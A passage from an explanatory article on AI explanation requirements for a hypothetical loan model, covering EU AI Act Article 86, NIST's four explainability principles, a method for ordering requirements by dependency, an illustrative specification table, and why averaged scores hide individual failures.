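It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. It covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed provisions. If a high-risk system was in use before those provisions start, the amended Act covers its operator only if the design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Read literally, this would exempt private lenders' existing models for now. Another reading is that the right already applies because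 Annex III already identifies the high-risk systems. The literal reading seems to fit the text better, but a lender that relied on it would risk a court disagreeing.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The European consumer organization BEUC interprets this as excluding cases covered by the GDPR's right to an explanation. If that reading is correct, Article 86 mainly extends the right to cases in which a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system.

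BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations should enable people to recognize breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to the authorities. BEUC also wants deployers that refuse to explain a decision to give their reasons by a short deadline. These proposals would link explanations to a route of appeal, but they go further than Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC warns that without official guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

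### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidance, made a similar distinction to the Court's in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The principles are:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
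- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system can meet the first principle with an explanation that is false or unreadable, so the second and third principles are separate requirements. Explanation accuracy is also different from decision accuracy, since the notice to the applicant with the payslips accurately explained a wrong decision.

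The knowledge limits principle is a requirement on both the model and how people use it. The constructed lender has no past applicants with savings and a short address history, or with no savings and a long one. These cases make up four of the eight possible input combinations, and the lender should have a person decide all four. The four principles don't cover who is accountable for a mistake, so an organization could follow them all and still have no appeals process.

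### Working out which requirements depend on others

An organization that faces a long list of requirements has to decide where to start. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* proposes three steps:

1. Choose a few final goals and work backwards to what each one presupposes. The result is a diagram in which an arrow from one requirement to another means that the first has to hold before anyone can meaningfully pursue the second.
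2. Judge how feasible each requirement is by asking whether it has a clear definition, a formal statement, a working implementation and a way to measure success. A requirement that has all four is ready to use. Others need a new mechanism first, or have to wait for the requirements they depend on.
3. Turn the gaps into specific tasks, and name the discipline best placed to do each one.

For the hypothetical lender, a useful appeal requires a notice that applicants understand, records, and an officer with the power to reverse decisions. Understanding the notice is worthwhile only if it is faithful, so the lender should fix an unfaithful notice before paying for a study of how well people understand it.

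The paper applies the steps to an audit that a system must pass before it can go on the market. The final goals are legal compliance and informed consent. These depend on properties of the AI system, such as resilience, which depend on explanations that auditors can access, understand and learn from. In the second step, the paper finds that researchers can already define and measure the faithfulness and robustness of explanations, but that it is mostly unclear how explanations could demonstrate the properties of the system itself. Fairness is a notable exception.

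Regulators and researchers need to agree on minimum requirements, and researchers also need to work out which explanation methods provide evidence about which system properties. Engineers need to build ways to verify what explanations reveal about a system, and psychologists need to test what auditors can understand. This work is meant to produce an audit report that gives the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, along with the claim's limits.

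The paper goes too far in making understandable explanations a prerequisite for every system property in the audit. Its reason is that the auditors rely on explanations for their information, but it also notes that most of these properties already have established measures that do not involve explanations. For example, comparing approval rates between groups requires only the decisions.

The direction of the arrows is also uncertain. The paper advises that requirements on explanations generally presuppose requirements on the AI system, but both of its examples put explanations first. In the other example, on human oversight, the robustness of the AI system depends on the robustness of its explanations, although a model can be robust without any explanations. The paper acknowledges that its diagrams, like its classification, depend on the authors' judgement, and that nobody has tested the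 approach on a large scale. A team could still use the three steps to organize its work if it can justify each arrow for its own system.

### A specification for the loan model

The following specification and its thresholds are invented for illustration. The lender approves applicants who score 5 or more, so only those with all three inputs qualify. Refused applicants get a notice listing every item they lack. A loan officer sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision.

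| Requirement | Target | Test | Threshold | Person responsible | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices are faithful | Method | For each of the 7 refused combinations, add the listed items, then every smaller selection of them, and rerun the model | Approval only when all the listed items are added, in all 7 | Lead data scientist | Pause automated notices and have staff write them; repair the method |
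| Notices are stable | Method | Regenerate 1,000 past notices with new random seeds and with recoded inputs | No differences | Lead data scientist | Repair the method and correct any wrong notices |
| Applicants understand notices | Explanation | 200 people predict decisions on altered applications, half with the notice and half without | 90% correct with the notice, and at least 20 points better than without | Head of customer communications | Rewrite the notice and test it on new people |
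| Officers catch mistakes | Human reader | Officers decide 100 old cases, in 20 of which the model was wrong | Accept 90% of right recommendations and reject 60% of wrong ones | Head of lending | Require a second officer; change the training or the screen |
| Approval rates are similar | Model | Compare groups' approval rates every quarter | Gap of at most 5 points | Owner of the model | Investigate the cause; change or withdraw the model |
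| The model stays within its experience | Model | Count past applicants with the same combination of inputs | At least 200 | Owner of the model | An officer decides without the score |
| Decisions are traceable | Institution | Retrieve the inputs, model version, score, notice and officer's reasons for 50 random decisions | All 50 complete | Head of operations | Release no new model version until the records are complete |
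| Appeals correct mistakes | Institution | Submit 20 test appeals about deliberately planted errors | All 20 corrected within 14 days | Director of complaints | A senior manager takes over; reopen similar refusals |

Each person in the table can change the thing they answer for.

The model refuses seven of the eight combinations, so on a comprehension test with one question for each combination, someone who always predicted a refusal would score 87.5%. The test should therefore use an equal number of approvals and refusals, which reduces that score to 50%.

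Officers who just meet their thresholds would make 84 correct decisions, compared with 80 if they accepted every recommendation. The sample of 50 records is a compromise, because if one record in 20 were incomplete, the lender would still have about an 8% chance of drawing 50 complete ones. It should therefore repeat the check regularly.

Other thresholds are policy choices. No calculation shows that a 5-point gap in approval rates is acceptable and a 6-point gap is not, and the lender might have good reasons to use a different measure of fairness. Whoever sets the threshold should record the reason for it.

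The specification sets out what has to be true but not how the explanation method works. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach proposed documenting the method in "fact sheets", which *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* describes as structured documents for recording assumptions and evaluation claims. They cover five areas: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. The lender could record, in that order, that the method works on any model with yes/no inputs, that its notices are for refused applicants, that each notice lists at most three items, that anyone who reads a notice can see the recipient's data, and which tests the method has passed. An auditor could then see at once that these tests don't show how the method performs on a model with continuous inputs.

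### Why a single combined score would hide a failure

Combining the eight requirements into one average score, as managers may prefer, can let a system pass when it fails one of them completely. Suppose the lender scores each requirement from 0 to 100 and sets the pass mark at an average of 80. If seven requirements score 95 and appeals score 0, the average is 83 and the system passes, even though the applicant with the payslips still has no way to get her refusal reversed.

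Giving appeals more weight would not solve the general problem. With a pass mark of 80, a system that fails one requirement completely and scores perfectly on the rest falls below the mark only if that requirement has more than 20% of the weight, and eight requirements cannot all have that much. With equal weights, the pass mark would have to be above 87.5 to rule out a complete failure on one requirement, and systems with partial failures could still pass. If half of all appeals went unanswered and everything else were perfect, the average would be almost 94.

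A combined score can help a buyer rank systems that have already met every threshold. Until then, the buyer needs to see each result separately, because a very stable notice does not help someone who cannot appeal.
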